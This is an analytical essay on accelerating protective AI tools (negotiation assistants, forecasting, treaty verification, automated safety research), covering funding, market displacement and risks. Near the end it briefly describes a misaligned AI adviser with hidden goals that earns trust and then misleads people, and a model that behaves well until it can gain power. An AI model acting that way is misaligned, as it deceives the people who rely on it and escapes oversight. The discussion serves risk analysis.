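If they split every issue down the middle, each gets 50 points. If A gets its way on funding, B gets its way on inspections, and they split the timetable, A gets 75 points and B gets 65, which is the best deal available. Suppose walking away is worth 40 points to each. The best deal gains them 60 points in total over walking away, and splitting everything gains them only 20, so an assistant that proposed the even split would score one third.

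The grader could also deduct marks when the tool reveals a delegation's limit or misdescribes a clause. Counting only the points won for one side would be simpler, but it would train the tool to bargain ruthlessly, which would also help people with worse aims. Neither score measures whether a parliament will later ratify the deal.

**Scaffolding.** One part of the software would interview the delegation about its priorities. Others would generate possible packages, check them against the delegation's instructions and explain the best ones. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* describes a pipeline that prepares people for mediation and similarly divides its work among several language-model modules.

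**Computing power.** As before, ten issues with three options each make 59,049 packages. Judging every package from each of the ten parties' viewpoints takes about 590,000 assessments. At 1,000 tokens per assessment and $10 per million tokens, that would cost about $5,900. A person who spent five minutes on each assessment would need about 27 years of full-time work. Even a small ministry could probably afford to have AI do it, so computing power is unlikely to be the bottleneck.

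**Approval.** The ministry's security staff would have to approve where its confidential instructions are stored and processed, and its lawyers would have to decide how long the system may keep them. The head of the delegation would have to agree to use the assistant. If a mediator used it instead, the negotiating parties might need to accept it too. CSIS warns that AI could undermine a mediation's neutrality or confidentiality, or the mediator's control of the process.

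The likely bottlenecks are therefore the secret records and the approvals. A team with a year to spare should probably apply for approval first and run practice negotiations while it waits. It could write the elaborate software later, when a better model might make that easy.

### Getting AI into government

The same obstacles affect the use of AI elsewhere in government. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommended that governments change or waive the rules that kept civil servants in sensitive jobs from using the best models. They also wanted governments to agree confidentiality terms with the main AI companies and to start training staff immediately.

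They wanted those agreements to cover future models. If approval takes eighteen months and companies release a new model every six, a ministry that approves one model at a time will always be about three models behind. A ministry could avoid this by approving a secure way of using a company's models and running a much shorter check on each new one.

Political distrust could remain even after a tool passes every security check. A reply on Forethought's newsletter accepted that distrust of AI models might hold back some tools, and suggested that tests for bias and flattery could help. A reader answered that even if the models were perfectly fair, half the people whose support these tools need would still see a left-wing bias and the other half a right-wing one. The reader suggested building a separate model and publishing all its training data. Critics could then check the data for bias, but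 they could still disagree about what balanced data would contain.

### Planning for cheap thinking

The diplomats' 590,000 assessments are an example of what Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt call planning for "abundant cognition". They advise looking for strategies that would take humans an absurd amount of work but become practical once AI can do large amounts of thinking. For example, an organisation could keep a database of everything it believes about a danger and have AI work out how each new piece of information affects its plans. Alignment researchers could have AI assess many possible changes to a model's internal numbers before choosing one, instead of relying on the usual automatic training.

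The advice also means dropping some work that AI will soon do cheaply. For the remaining work, the advice is to start with tasks that come up often, have clear inputs and outputs, and are feasible for current AI. It also includes using standard templates and clear documentation, so that an AI has the information about the office it needs to take over a task.

Abundant AI thinking can also move the bottleneck to a later stage, such as testing or checking. If a laboratory can test only ten ideas a month, raising its supply from ten to twenty doesn't help unless AI also helps it choose which ones to test. Project Glasswing had a similar problem when AI found software flaws faster than volunteers could repair them. The diplomats could face it too, since they might have time to read only ten of the 59,049 packages and would have to trust the software to choose them. Strategies that depend on abundant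 AI thinking therefore work best when checking takes little time and money, or when somebody has set aside both for it.

### What people have tried

Several funders have supported this kind of work since March 2025, mostly on epistemic tools. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* brought researchers and builders together in the San Francisco Bay Area from July to October 2025 for pilot projects in epistemics and coordination. The foundation had also supported Cotton-Barratt's work, so the fellowship is not a case of the 2025 paper persuading an outside funder.

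The Cosmos Institute and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, offered small grants for AI that promotes truth-seeking. The funding directory Granted AI lists the terms. The second-round winners listed in the Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* included a search engine for counter-claims and an attempt to build an AI that is enjoyable to use without flattering people.

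The largest sum came from the *Request for Proposals* issued by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, for projects on AI forecasting and sound reasoning. It covered several of the levers, including software that writes new forecasting questions for training, benchmarks of whether forecasts are useful to decision-makers, and tools that explain a forecast's reasoning. The Sloan Foundation (2026) gave the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, a single grant to try out ways of using AI for collective problem-solving.

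| Programme | Money offered | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Foundation fellowship | $25,000–50,000 per person | 12 weeks |
| Cosmos Institute and FIRE | $1,000–10,000 per project, from a $1 million programme | 90 days to build a prototype |
| Coefficient Giving | $100,000–1 million for a typical project, $8–10 million planned in total | 6 months to 2 years |
| Sloan Foundation | $100,000 | – |

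These sums are small by the standards of AI. Even Coefficient Giving's full plan was worth about a tenth of the free model use that Anthropic offered for Project Glasswing. The call for proposals closed in early February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer proposals than planned.

One of the clearest results comes from Community Notes. Young's *World's First AI Community Note* describes building a bot that wrote the first AI note to win the public's approval. Young doubts the work would have happened without money from the investor Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Foundation. X had started accepting automated notes in July 2025. According to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

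Adoption was that fast largely because X removed a barrier that had nothing to do with AI. Readers did not have to install anything or change their habits, and a system for rating notes already existed. The figure measures how many notes the bots supplied, though, and is only weak evidence that readers became better informed. It also means a few anonymous operators now have a large influence on a system that X set up to include many voices.

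*DeliberationBench* also came from this funding, with support from the Future of Life Foundation and a joint grant from the Cosmos Institute and FIRE.

There is less to report about the designs Forethought published in February 2026. When a reader asked on its newsletter whether anyone was working on automated scenario planning, a reply pointed to a project called Deep Future. According to the same discussion, several projects from the 2025 fellowship were continuing, some with the foundation's support, but it was uncertain whether there would be another fellowship.

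### Who should build the interface?

In an online discussion of the 2025 paper, one reader agreed that the idea deserved more attention but thought about 5% of people working on existential risk should focus on it, rather than the paper's 30%. The reader argued that these people should concentrate on work that needs their knowledge and judgement. They could provide drafts, meeting notes and finished reports for training an automated safety researcher, and then grade its work. Contractors could build the interfaces, or everyone could use ordinary commercial products. The reader did not expect the data to take long to collect, since most organisations keep their old documents.

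A defender of the paper replied that some people who care about existential risk are probably good at designing interfaces. They added that hiring a contractor is only a way of getting work done, and that work which needs only money can still be a high priority. Interfaces might not be an important bottleneck for automated alignment research, but the defender did not accept that alignment research was clearly the most important application.

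According to the reply, the reader's data would be useful, but the list was too narrow. People who work on existential risk have no special supply of records from international negotiations, and many of the best examples of careful reasoning come from other fields. Finding an equivalent of AlphaGo's self-play, so that AI could generate its own practice material, might also be more valuable. The reader largely agreed about the data, suggested asking top forecasters to record how they work, and admitted knowing almost nothing about interface design.

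The reader's distinction between work that needs special knowledge and work that doesn't is useful, but it doesn't match the division between data and interfaces. In the diplomats' case, a contractor with little training could scan declassified archives. The interface is harder to hand over, because its designer has to know who may see a delegation's instructions, when those instructions change, and how much a tired negotiator can take in.

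## Would the market build these tools anyway?

Working to speed up a tool's arrival achieves nothing if a company was about to release the same one. The value of the work depends on counterfactual acceleration, which is how much earlier the tool arrives because of it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expected this to range from weeks to years, but someone less optimistic could put it at zero.

### Swamped, displaced or obsolete

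Moorhouse pressed Vaintrob on this question in their podcast conversation. One worry is that if a tool is profitable, investors will soon put far more money into it than any charity could. A nonprofit with a million dollars might lead for a few months before a company with a hundred million overtakes it, and the tool ends up where it would have been anyway.

Displacement can happen even when funding is scarce. Suppose a foundation pays for a fact-checking start-up that an ordinary investor was about to fund, and the investor puts the money into a shopping app instead. Even if the start-up does well, the foundation's grant has only added the shopping app, because the start-up would have been funded anyway.

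A tool can also become obsolete. Moorhouse compared specialised AI tools to specialised computers in the early days of personal computing, when anyone who waited five years could get the same power cheaply. The problem may be worse for AI because of what researchers call the "bitter lesson", that general methods using more computing power tend to overtake specialised ones. Forethought gives the example of older translation software, which deep learning replaced. A new model might do the tool's job unaided, or it might work so differently that the tool no longer runs on it.

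### Slow markets and missing customers

Forethought accepts that all of this happens, but thinks the market might take a year or two to respond, which is a long time when AI is improving quickly.

Vaintrob also thought the market was leaving a lot undone. In early 2025, AI companies made up 80 or 90% of start-up incubator Y Combinator's latest group, and she had heard that they were growing several times faster than other start-ups. When newcomers grow that fast, there are probably more good opportunities than people to take them, but the growth also attracts more newcomers, so this argument has probably weakened. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, but spending on general models does not by itself give a ministry software it can use.

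Qureshi uses COVID-19 vaccines to illustrate the delay between an invention and a product. Researchers had proved the underlying mRNA technology by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines arrived only in late 2020. The example is weaker than it looks, since nobody could have made the vaccines before the virus existed.

A lack of paying customers is a more lasting problem than a slow market. Some tools mainly benefit people who will never pay for them, or users with small technology budgets, such as government officials. Moorhouse doubted that cybersecurity had this problem, since it is a huge industry whose customers include AI companies willing to spend billions. Vaintrob replied that governments and biotechnology companies were still spending too little, because they would bear only part of the harm from a disaster.

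Suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. A security measure that makes theft one percentage point less likely is worth $10 million to the developer and $100 million to the world. If the measure costs $30 million, even a rich developer has no commercial reason to buy it.

Vaintrob replied that even if the next model soon made a tool obsolete, people might need the tool in the months before that. A short-lived tool can also help later work. Better forecasting software, for example, produces data for training its successors and can speed up research on forecasting.

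Forethought suggests two ways to cope with rapid change. A team can aim for quick results, since the near future is easier to predict, or it can work on something durable. A good dataset, for example, could help train almost any later model, while instructions tuned to one model may be useless with the next. Work that needs human participants or experiments on living things is also harder for later AI to reproduce quickly.

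A project can also use the market instead of competing with it, by showing investors that people want the product. Qureshi describes how Ought, a research lab founded in 2019 to scale up good reasoning, launched the AI research assistant Elicit, which later became a separate company. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind now sell "deep research" tools too, so it is unclear how long researchers would have waited for such a tool without Ought.

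### How many months does a project buy?

Suppose a team could deliver a tool six months before it would otherwise arrive. It has a 60% chance of succeeding, and if it succeeds, there is a 50% chance that it has only displaced similar work. The expected gain is

6 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.8 months

The 1.8-month gain is an average of two outcomes, a 30% chance of gaining six months and a 70% chance of gaining nothing. In some of the cases where the team gains nothing, it still has a working product and happy users, so the project looks like a success. A funder who counts only working products would think the project had a 60% chance of achieving its aim.

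The result changes a great deal with the kind of tool. These figures are invented, but they show how:

| Project | Months early | Chance of success | Chance of displacement | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tool for traders | 2 | 70% | 90% | 0.14 months (4 days) |
| General negotiation assistant | 6 | 60% | 50% | 1.8 months |
| Tool for checking a treaty | 18 | 20% | 10% | 3.2 months |

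The treaty tool comes out best, although it will probably fail. The least commercial project is not always the best one, however, because a lack of paying customers makes both displacement and adoption less likely. If the treaty tool's chance of success were 5% instead of 20%, its expected gain would fall to 0.8 months.

The calculation counts displacement as a complete waste, which is slightly too pessimistic because the displaced investor might fund another protective tool.

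A six-month head start is realistic, at least in forecasting. In November 2026 Alexander put general models about six months behind the specialised systems built on top of them. In July, Astral Codex Ten had reported an earlier Metaculus estimate that specialised scaffolding was equivalent to nine months of progress in the underlying models. Scaffolding therefore gives a lead until the general models catch up, much as both sides of the argument would expect.

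Whether a temporary lead is useful depends on when people need the tool. Suppose one crucial negotiation will take place at an unknown time in the next three years. A six-month lead has a one in six chance of covering it. Since the project has only a 30% chance of producing that lead, the overall chance is 5%. If the team knows the date of the talks and can time its work to match, the chance rises to 30%, which is a strong reason to build for events that are already scheduled.

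### Waiting for the price to fall

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

At that rate, waiting six months cuts the cost by a factor of √13, or about 3.6. Model use that costs $100,000 today would then cost about $28,000.

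The saving is largest for abilities that only the newest models have. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Waiting six months would therefore cut the cost almost ninefold at first and about twofold two years later. Estimates also differ between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier figures of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold a year for two sets of mathematics problems, so the six-month saving would be about fivefold for one set and less than twofold for the other.

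But model use is only part of what a tool costs. If a $1 million project spends $200,000 on model use and the rest on salaries, legal advice and user trials, waiting six months saves about $145,000 of the total. Waiting would also cut the cost of the diplomats' search through every possible package from $5,900 to about $1,600, but that saving hardly justifies missing a round of talks.

A reader of the Epoch AI article made the related point that anyone who wants finished work they can rely on also has to pay for failed attempts, checking, and a person to approve the result. The reader expected the price of all that to fall much more slowly. The reader had no data, but one of Epoch AI's own tests is consistent with this view. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that topped its index of AI capabilities, real tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for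 an employee.

A better reason to wait is that new models also speed up the building. Suppose a tool would take a team 12 months with today's models, and that in six months a new model will make the work three times as fast:

- If the team waits for the new model, it needs four months after that and finishes in month 10.
- If it starts now, it has done half the work by month six. The other half takes two months, so it finishes in month 8.
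- If it starts now but the new model makes everything it has done useless, it finishes in month 10 and has wasted six months' pay.

Starting early therefore helps only as far as the early work survives, as records, security approvals and users' trust mostly do.

### Who has paid so far?

The incentive to build these tools varies a lot, even among tools of the same kind. This is a rough guide to where the market is likely to leave gaps:

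| Tool | Who has a reason to pay | What they are likely to neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Traders and companies | Slow, strategic questions with no trade to make |
| Fact-checking | Social networks, financial firms | Free corrections for everyone |
| AI for philosophy | Almost nobody | Nearly all of it |
| Negotiation | Companies arranging mergers and contracts | Small delegations and talks with many parties |
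| Treaty verification | Governments, once a treaty looks likely | Anything that must exist before then |
| Alignment research | AI companies | Work that would delay a profitable product |
| Information security | AI companies, banks, governments | Software that volunteers maintain |
| Pathogen screening | DNA suppliers, if customers or laws demand it | Suppliers that nobody makes take part |

Ordinary market demand may never produce tools for verifying treaties. Governments have little reason to buy a system for checking a treaty that does not exist, but they may refuse to negotiate the treaty because nobody could check compliance.

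Forecasting is the clearest case of the market building these tools itself. The start-ups FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen built leading systems, mostly on top of general models, and they had an obvious financial motive. One founder told Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a site where people bet on future events. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. These are the founders' own accounts, though Alexander believed them. Results like these would attract investors without a philanthropist's help.

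Qureshi expected financial trading to produce forecasting tools by default, but saw much less commercial pressure to predict other things. The benefits have spread further than that suggests. Alexander notes that all three companies also offer conditional forecasts, which could help governments choose between policies. In November 2026 there was still no good evidence that those forecasts work, though the Forecasting Research Institute, rather than any of the sellers, was preparing a test.

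AI companies have also had their own reasons to automate alignment research. In a programme at Anthropic, agents running on an ordinary general-purpose model corrected ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models. In security, Project Glasswing also relied on a general-purpose model. What happened afterwards fits the theory about missing customers fairly well, because businesses quickly repaired their own code while reports piled up for the volunteers.

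Other cases are mixed. General models could write good Community Notes, but the first AI note to win approval also depended on philanthropic money and on X opening its system to bots. General models can also negotiate supply contracts and sales of second-hand snowboards competently, but diplomats would also need confidential records and security approvals, which these models don't provide. Tools for treaty verification and philosophy have advanced least and are among those with the fewest natural buyers.

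This record supports the view that the market would build forecasting tools anyway and, to a lesser extent, tools for alignment research. It is weaker evidence that the remaining tools need charitable funding. Treaty verification may have lagged because it is technically hard, in which case more money or people might not speed it up much. We also can't observe what would have happened to AI notes without the grants.

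### How many people should do this?

Different views of the market help explain why Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt wanted about 30% of people working on existential risk to focus on these applications, while a commenter on their paper preferred about 5%. The commenter expected the market to produce most epistemic and coordination tools anyway, because politicians, business leaders and academics would like to know which policies will be popular or which findings will hold up, and companies would like help with mergers. The commenter thought most of the opportunity was in automating research on AI safety, governance and strategy, where companies have less incentive to invest.

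One of the paper's two authors replied that these markets would exist eventually, but that the aim was to have the tools sooner, even if only slightly. The author added that the most useful specialised versions might not be among the most profitable, and that the reader's argument applied to safety research as well. Whichever company is winning the race to build advanced AI has an obvious interest in making it safe, so it could be expected to automate safety research without help. The reader largely agreed.

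Companies have since built forecasting tools, as the reader expected, and have begun to automate safety research, as the author's comparison implied. Neither the reader nor the author can now assume that the market would ignore their favourite application.

In a profile of the area for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Qureshi rates the work "sometimes recommended" and suggests that a few hundred more people should do it, preferably thoughtful and entrepreneurial ones. Few jobs exist, so many of them would have to start their own projects. She expects some of the work to achieve very little, but these people could prepare the way for others if the field proves promising. She adds that Forethought's researchers are more optimistic and that 80,000 Hours may be underrating the area. Her profile draws heavily on their paper, and Vaintrob advised her on it, so it is not an independent check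 of the argument.

The three figures are hard to compare because two are shares of a field and one is a number of people. If 1,000 people work on existential risk, 30% is 300, which is about what 80,000 Hours suggests. If 5,000 do, 30% is 1,500 and even the sceptical reader's 5% is 250. Both percentages also include people who automate safety research, while Qureshi's figure does not.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about displacement. In the negotiation assistant example, raising the chance of displacement from 50% to 90% cuts the expected gain from 1.8 months to 0.36. A fivefold difference in what a typical project achieves could easily change a recommendation from 30% to 5%. Timing matters too. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt saw an advantage in arriving early, whereas a careers adviser has to consider whether a newcomer can find a job and do something useful in it.

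Events since 2025 support a smaller and more specialised effort than the paper proposed, at least outside safety research. The remaining gaps need people who can test forecasts that no trader cares about, build hardware that rival states will both accept, or get software through a ministry's security review. Many of these people have never worked on existential risk, so hiring them may do more than moving 30% of the existing field into this work.

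## Could speeding up these tools do harm?

Getting a protective tool sooner is not necessarily good, because work on it might also make dangerous AI arrive sooner, help people with bad aims, lead many governments to make the same mistake, or divert effort from slowing AI down.

### Less time to prepare

If work on one application speeds up AI in general, everybody has less time to prepare for advanced AI. How much this matters depends on the tool. Forethought regards some applications, such as negotiation aids, as peripheral to AI progress. A better negotiation aid doesn't help anyone train a stronger model, so it can only indirectly affect when advanced AI arrives. It might bring that date closer by adding to the hype and attracting investment, or delay it by drawing talented people away from more central work. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small.

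Spending figures support this. Coefficient Giving's planned spending on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning was about a thousandth of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

Other tools have spillovers. Software that surveys past research, proposes an experiment, writes the code and interprets the results can be used for safety research, but also for research that makes AI more capable. For such tools, Forethought proposes comparing the expected benefit of having the tool earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if nobody pursued the tool and advanced AI came later as a result.

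Suppose each extra month of preparation lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. A negotiation aid that brings advanced AI forward by one day raises the risk by less than 0.01 points, so even a very small benefit would justify building it. A research tool that brings advanced AI forward by three months raises the risk by 0.6 points, so it has to reduce the risk by more than that to be worth building. Someone who thinks a month of preparation lowers the risk by a full point would require a reduction of more than three points from the same tool. People disagree widely about how much a month of preparation helps, so Forethought doubts that any single answer will satisfy everyone.

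The harm from also speeding up advanced AI is easy to underestimate. If a project brings a protective tool forward by six months and advanced AI forward by two, defenders gain four months on that tool but have two months less for every other preparation, from treaties to mask stockpiles.

The balance also changes with time. Forethought argues that going without AI's help becomes a bigger disadvantage as AI does more of the world's important work. Carlsmith says that refusing to use AI for safety while everyone else uses it for everything would selectively slow the safety-relevant parts of the economy. The spillovers have probably shrunk too. AI companies were already automating much of their research by late 2026, so they would learn less from an outside team's tool for safety research than they would have in early 2025.

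### From forecasting to planning

Qureshi's more specific worry is that work on forecasting could make AI systems better at planning. AI that plans very well might be able to disempower people.

The two skills are closely related. Suppose a system can reliably answer questions like "if I do this, how likely is that?" An AI agent could list a hundred actions, ask about each one, and choose the one most likely to achieve its goal. The conditional forecasts that help governments choose between policies would therefore help such an agent too, much more than a forecast of who will win an election would.

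People could misuse the same ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "super-strategy" for AI that helps its users outmanoeuvre everyone else. It might play their opponents off against one another, find loopholes in the rules, or search for blackmail material. It could also simulate thousands of strategies, using accurate models of how other important people would react. The automated scenario planning that Forethought wants works in a similar way, and a ministry could use it to prevent a war.

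Specialised forecasting software is perhaps only six to nine months ahead of general models, so building it probably gives a would-be schemer at most that much of a head start. Training a general model to forecast seems riskier, because everyone who uses the model gets the skill.

Qureshi advises people to choose lower-risk applications where they can, and considers fact-checking much safer than tools that rely on strategic planning or persuasion. This advice is sensible, but it counts against conditional forecasting and scenario planning, which are among the tools most likely to warn a government about a new danger.

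### Mistakes or malice?

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that some coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power at everyone else's expense. Even a dictator currently depends on officials and soldiers who might desert. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a loyal automated army and bureaucracy would remove this check. Coordination tools could help plotters earlier, while they still have to trust each other, by making their promises binding or confirming that none of them has talked.

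Tools that make negotiation easier should help large groups most, because small groups could already manage without them. Five people have only 10 pairs who might need to reach an understanding, while 5,000 people have about 12.5 million. Tools for secrecy and binding promises are more useful to a clique.

Qureshi replies that people with truly malicious intentions are not that common. She thinks most harmful decisions happen because people misunderstand a situation, fail to foresee the consequences, or can't find a solution that leaves everyone better off. Her examples are companies that pollute rivers and governments that start unnecessary wars. Better tools would help with all three problems.

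The river example is less convincing than the wars. A company may know that it is damaging a river and carry on because other people suffer the harm. It isn't malicious, but a better forecast won't change its mind. A negotiation tool might change it, if the tool helped thousands of people downstream to organise and strike a deal.

Even if malice is rare, a few people could do most of the damage. Suppose that among 100 users of a tool, 99 each use it to avoid one unit of harm, and one has bad intentions and causes h extra units. The tool does more good than harm only if h is below 99. For a fact-checker, h is probably small. If the tool helps the one bad user to seize a country or release a virus, h could be in the millions, far more than the harm the other 99 avoid.

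Qureshi's reply is therefore persuasive for tools whose worst use is only moderately bad. She accepts that it is a generalisation, and advises builders to assess each tool's misuse risks and get help doing so. She also cites Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin's point that a world where everyone coordinates with everyone may be far better than one where nobody does, but not every step towards it is necessarily an improvement. If only a few parties can coordinate, they may collude against the rest.

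*Defense favoured coordination design sketches* says that speeding up some versions of these technologies will probably be good on balance, partly because they would help the rest of society organise against such abuses. It adds that this depends heavily on design details, and that any project in the area needs to take special care.

### Threats that nobody can take back

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt worried in particular about commitment tools, which would make a promise or a threat impossible to break. They feared a race to extort opponents with credible threats.

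Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100. Either could threaten to fight unless it receives 80, but a war would leave each of them with a loss of 50. Without a commitment tool, neither believes such a threat, since a state that failed to get its way would do better to back down. They settle on 50 each. Now suppose that each state can hand the decision to an automated army that is certain to carry out the threat:

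| | Second state commits to getting 80 | Second state stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **First state commits to getting 80** | Both lose 50 | First gets 80, second gets 20 |
| **First state stays flexible** | First gets 20, second gets 80 | Both get 50 |

If one state visibly commits first, the other gives in, because getting 20 is better than fighting a war. Both therefore have a reason to commit quickly, before they have thought very hard about it. If neither can see the other's choice, one stable outcome is for each to commit 30% of the time. In 9% of cases both commit, and they fight a war that neither wanted. Even though the tool works perfectly, each state's average result falls from 50 to 41.

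Commitment tools would also change who can credibly make the most extreme threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that a group that values many human lives, including its own, can't credibly threaten to destroy them. Blackmail with an engineered virus therefore favours groups reckless enough to carry it out. With a commitment tool, a sane government could make such threats credible too. But it could also commit to retaliating against any attack that uses weapons of mass destruction, which might deter such attacks.

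It may be difficult to prevent harm by building only tools that bind parties by mutual consent, as a treaty does. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two nations verifiably restricting their automated armies to obey a treaty. A nation that can do this could probably also bind its own army to carry out a threat.

Another danger is that willing parties will make agreements that lock in a choice before they are wise enough to make it. Suppose the European empires of 1925 had been able to sign an unbreakable treaty to protect one another's colonies forever. They would have signed willingly, and the people of the colonies would have had no say. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that such agreements could last indefinitely even if both sides came to regret them.

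If all the signatories regret a treaty, letting them cancel it together would solve the problem. That wouldn't have helped the colonies, but an expiry date would have. For space, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that restrictions on claiming resources could be temporary, or could take effect only under agreed conditions, such as once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. A temporary promise is of little use in their proposed bargain between the United States and China, because the loser of the race to superintelligence has little reason to trust a deal that lets the winner stop sharing power after ten years. That bargain needs some permanent terms, but the safest version would probably make only the promise not to dominate the other side permanent and leave everything else open to revision.

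### When wide access helps

Qureshi suggests making the tools widely available and helping important institutions use them, so that no single group gains a dangerous advantage. She expects this to take dedicated effort, because the most powerful actors will have better technology by default.

Wide access works well against harms that arise when only some people have a tool. If one side in a negotiation has an excellent AI delegate, giving the other side an equally good one removes most of the advantage. The same is true of forecasting. But wide access doesn't help when a single user can do the harm. If software helps people design a virus, giving it to everybody adds potential attackers without protecting anyone. Commitment tools also seem to become more dangerous as access widens, since each additional party that can make an unbreakable threat creates more chances for two threats to conflict.

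Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, provide the widest access, but their developers give up most of their control. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American government evaluation of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model was well behind the leading American ones at offensive hacking, but its safeguards did not block such work and it did not refuse to help. An open model could provide a negotiation assistant to every small delegation in the world, but it would also be available to anyone who wanted to use it for other purposes, such as hacking.

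A middle course is to give everyone access to a hosted service, with the model kept on the developer's own computers. The developer can then refuse dangerous requests and fix mistakes later. But it can also see what users ask and could cut them off, which a rival government might find unacceptable.

### One adviser for everyone

If almost everyone consults the same few AI models, they may all be wrong at the same time. Suppose 100 governments each ask an AI whether a new technology is safe, and the AI's answer is wrong 5% of the time. On average, five governments get bad advice, whether they use the same model or different ones. If the errors are independent, the chance that 20 or more governments get bad advice is about one in ten million. If they all use the same model and it gives them the same answer, there is a 5% chance that all 100 are wrong, with none left to warn the others.

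Consulting several AI tools may not protect users much against errors. Several leading forecasting systems rely on general models from the same few companies, so a blind spot in one model could affect every tool built on it. Developers could measure the problem by putting the same questions to several systems and counting how often they are wrong together. If two systems are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 1% of the time. If both are wrong 8% of the time, the second system is right in only a fifth of the cases where the first is wrong.

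Bias is harder to detect than ordinary error because biased answers may concern questions that nobody can check. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that people will come to trust an AI with a strong forecasting record, and that this trust could extend to more controversial matters. That would be useful, but a model can be excellent at forecasting elections and still give slanted answers about how much power its developer should have.

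Misaligned advisers would be worse than advisers that make ordinary mistakes at random. An AI with hidden goals could give good advice for years and mislead people only when it mattered most, and they would be more vulnerable because its track record had led them to trust it. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar danger in training, where a misaligned model might behave well until it had a chance to gain power.

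Depending on AI can do harm even if the AI does exactly what people want. Carlsmith worries that handing over safety work could weaken people's understanding of the world and leave them exposed to problems they hadn't anticipated. Competition makes this dependence hard to avoid. If delegating to AI works better than taking its advice, as it did in the bargaining games run by Zhu and colleagues, a ministry that checks everything may lose out to one that doesn't. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a larger version of this, "value erosion", in which people voluntarily hand over one function after another to more competent AI and end up with little influence over their own society.

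The remedies are fairly ordinary. A government can consult models from different developers, ask its officials for their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, and keep some people trained to work without AI. These measures take money and time, which the tools are meant to save. The need for different models also complicates the case for wide access, because the cheapest way to provide everyone with a good AI adviser is to use the same model for all of them.

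### Speeding up or slowing down?

Speeding up these tools might also do harm by drawing in people who would otherwise have worked on slowing AI down. Forethought supports slowing dangerous developments too, but considers this less promising and less neglected than speeding up protective applications.

"AI Tools for Existential Security" favors speeding up beneficial tools over slowing down powerful technologies partly because speeding up is more cooperative. Many people are working hard on powerful technologies, and delays often have real downsides, so trying to slow the work means fighting those people. Almost everybody can support a better fact-checker or an earlier vaccine.

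Speeding up a tool is also easier than stopping one, because it doesn't require consensus. Someone who wants a tool can build it, but to stop a dangerous one they would have to stop everyone, since one team's breakthrough is enough to produce it. Where the financial rewards are large, other investors and developers are likely to replace any who withdraw.

But the freedom to act without consensus also removes a safeguard. Suppose a tool is harmful on balance, and ten teams independently consider building it. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them builds it. This matters most for commitment tools and research automation, where the harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision.

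Holding back doesn't always require consensus either. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its new open-weight model in October. According to Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot kept the model's general coding skills and said that it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On its in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the models scored as follows:

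| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. They kept the new model from overtaking DeepSeek's. So one company, acting alone, did avoid pushing the frontier forward. Still, anyone who wanted a better open model for hacking could use DeepSeek's, as one would expect from Forethought's argument.

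A more radical objection is that AI labour won't solve the central problem, alignment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) considered it very unlikely that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI had made public communication and policy its top priority and was relatively more hopeful about international agreements to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. Its leaders want enhanced humans to solve alignment, which would require a long pause in AI development. As Carlsmith describes their view, AI will remain unhelpful or unsafe for this work until someone makes radical progress on it, and unenhanced humans can't make that progress.

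People who hold such views argue that a plan to have AI solve alignment has its steps in the wrong order, because you need an aligned AI before you can trust its work on alignment. Carlsmith takes this seriously, but thinks it would be "extremely foolish" to give up on AI labour now, without having made a very serious effort to use it. He is more optimistic than they are about automated alignment research, and doubts that a long global pause is achievable. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether automated alignment research or a long pause, both of them difficult, is less likely to fail.

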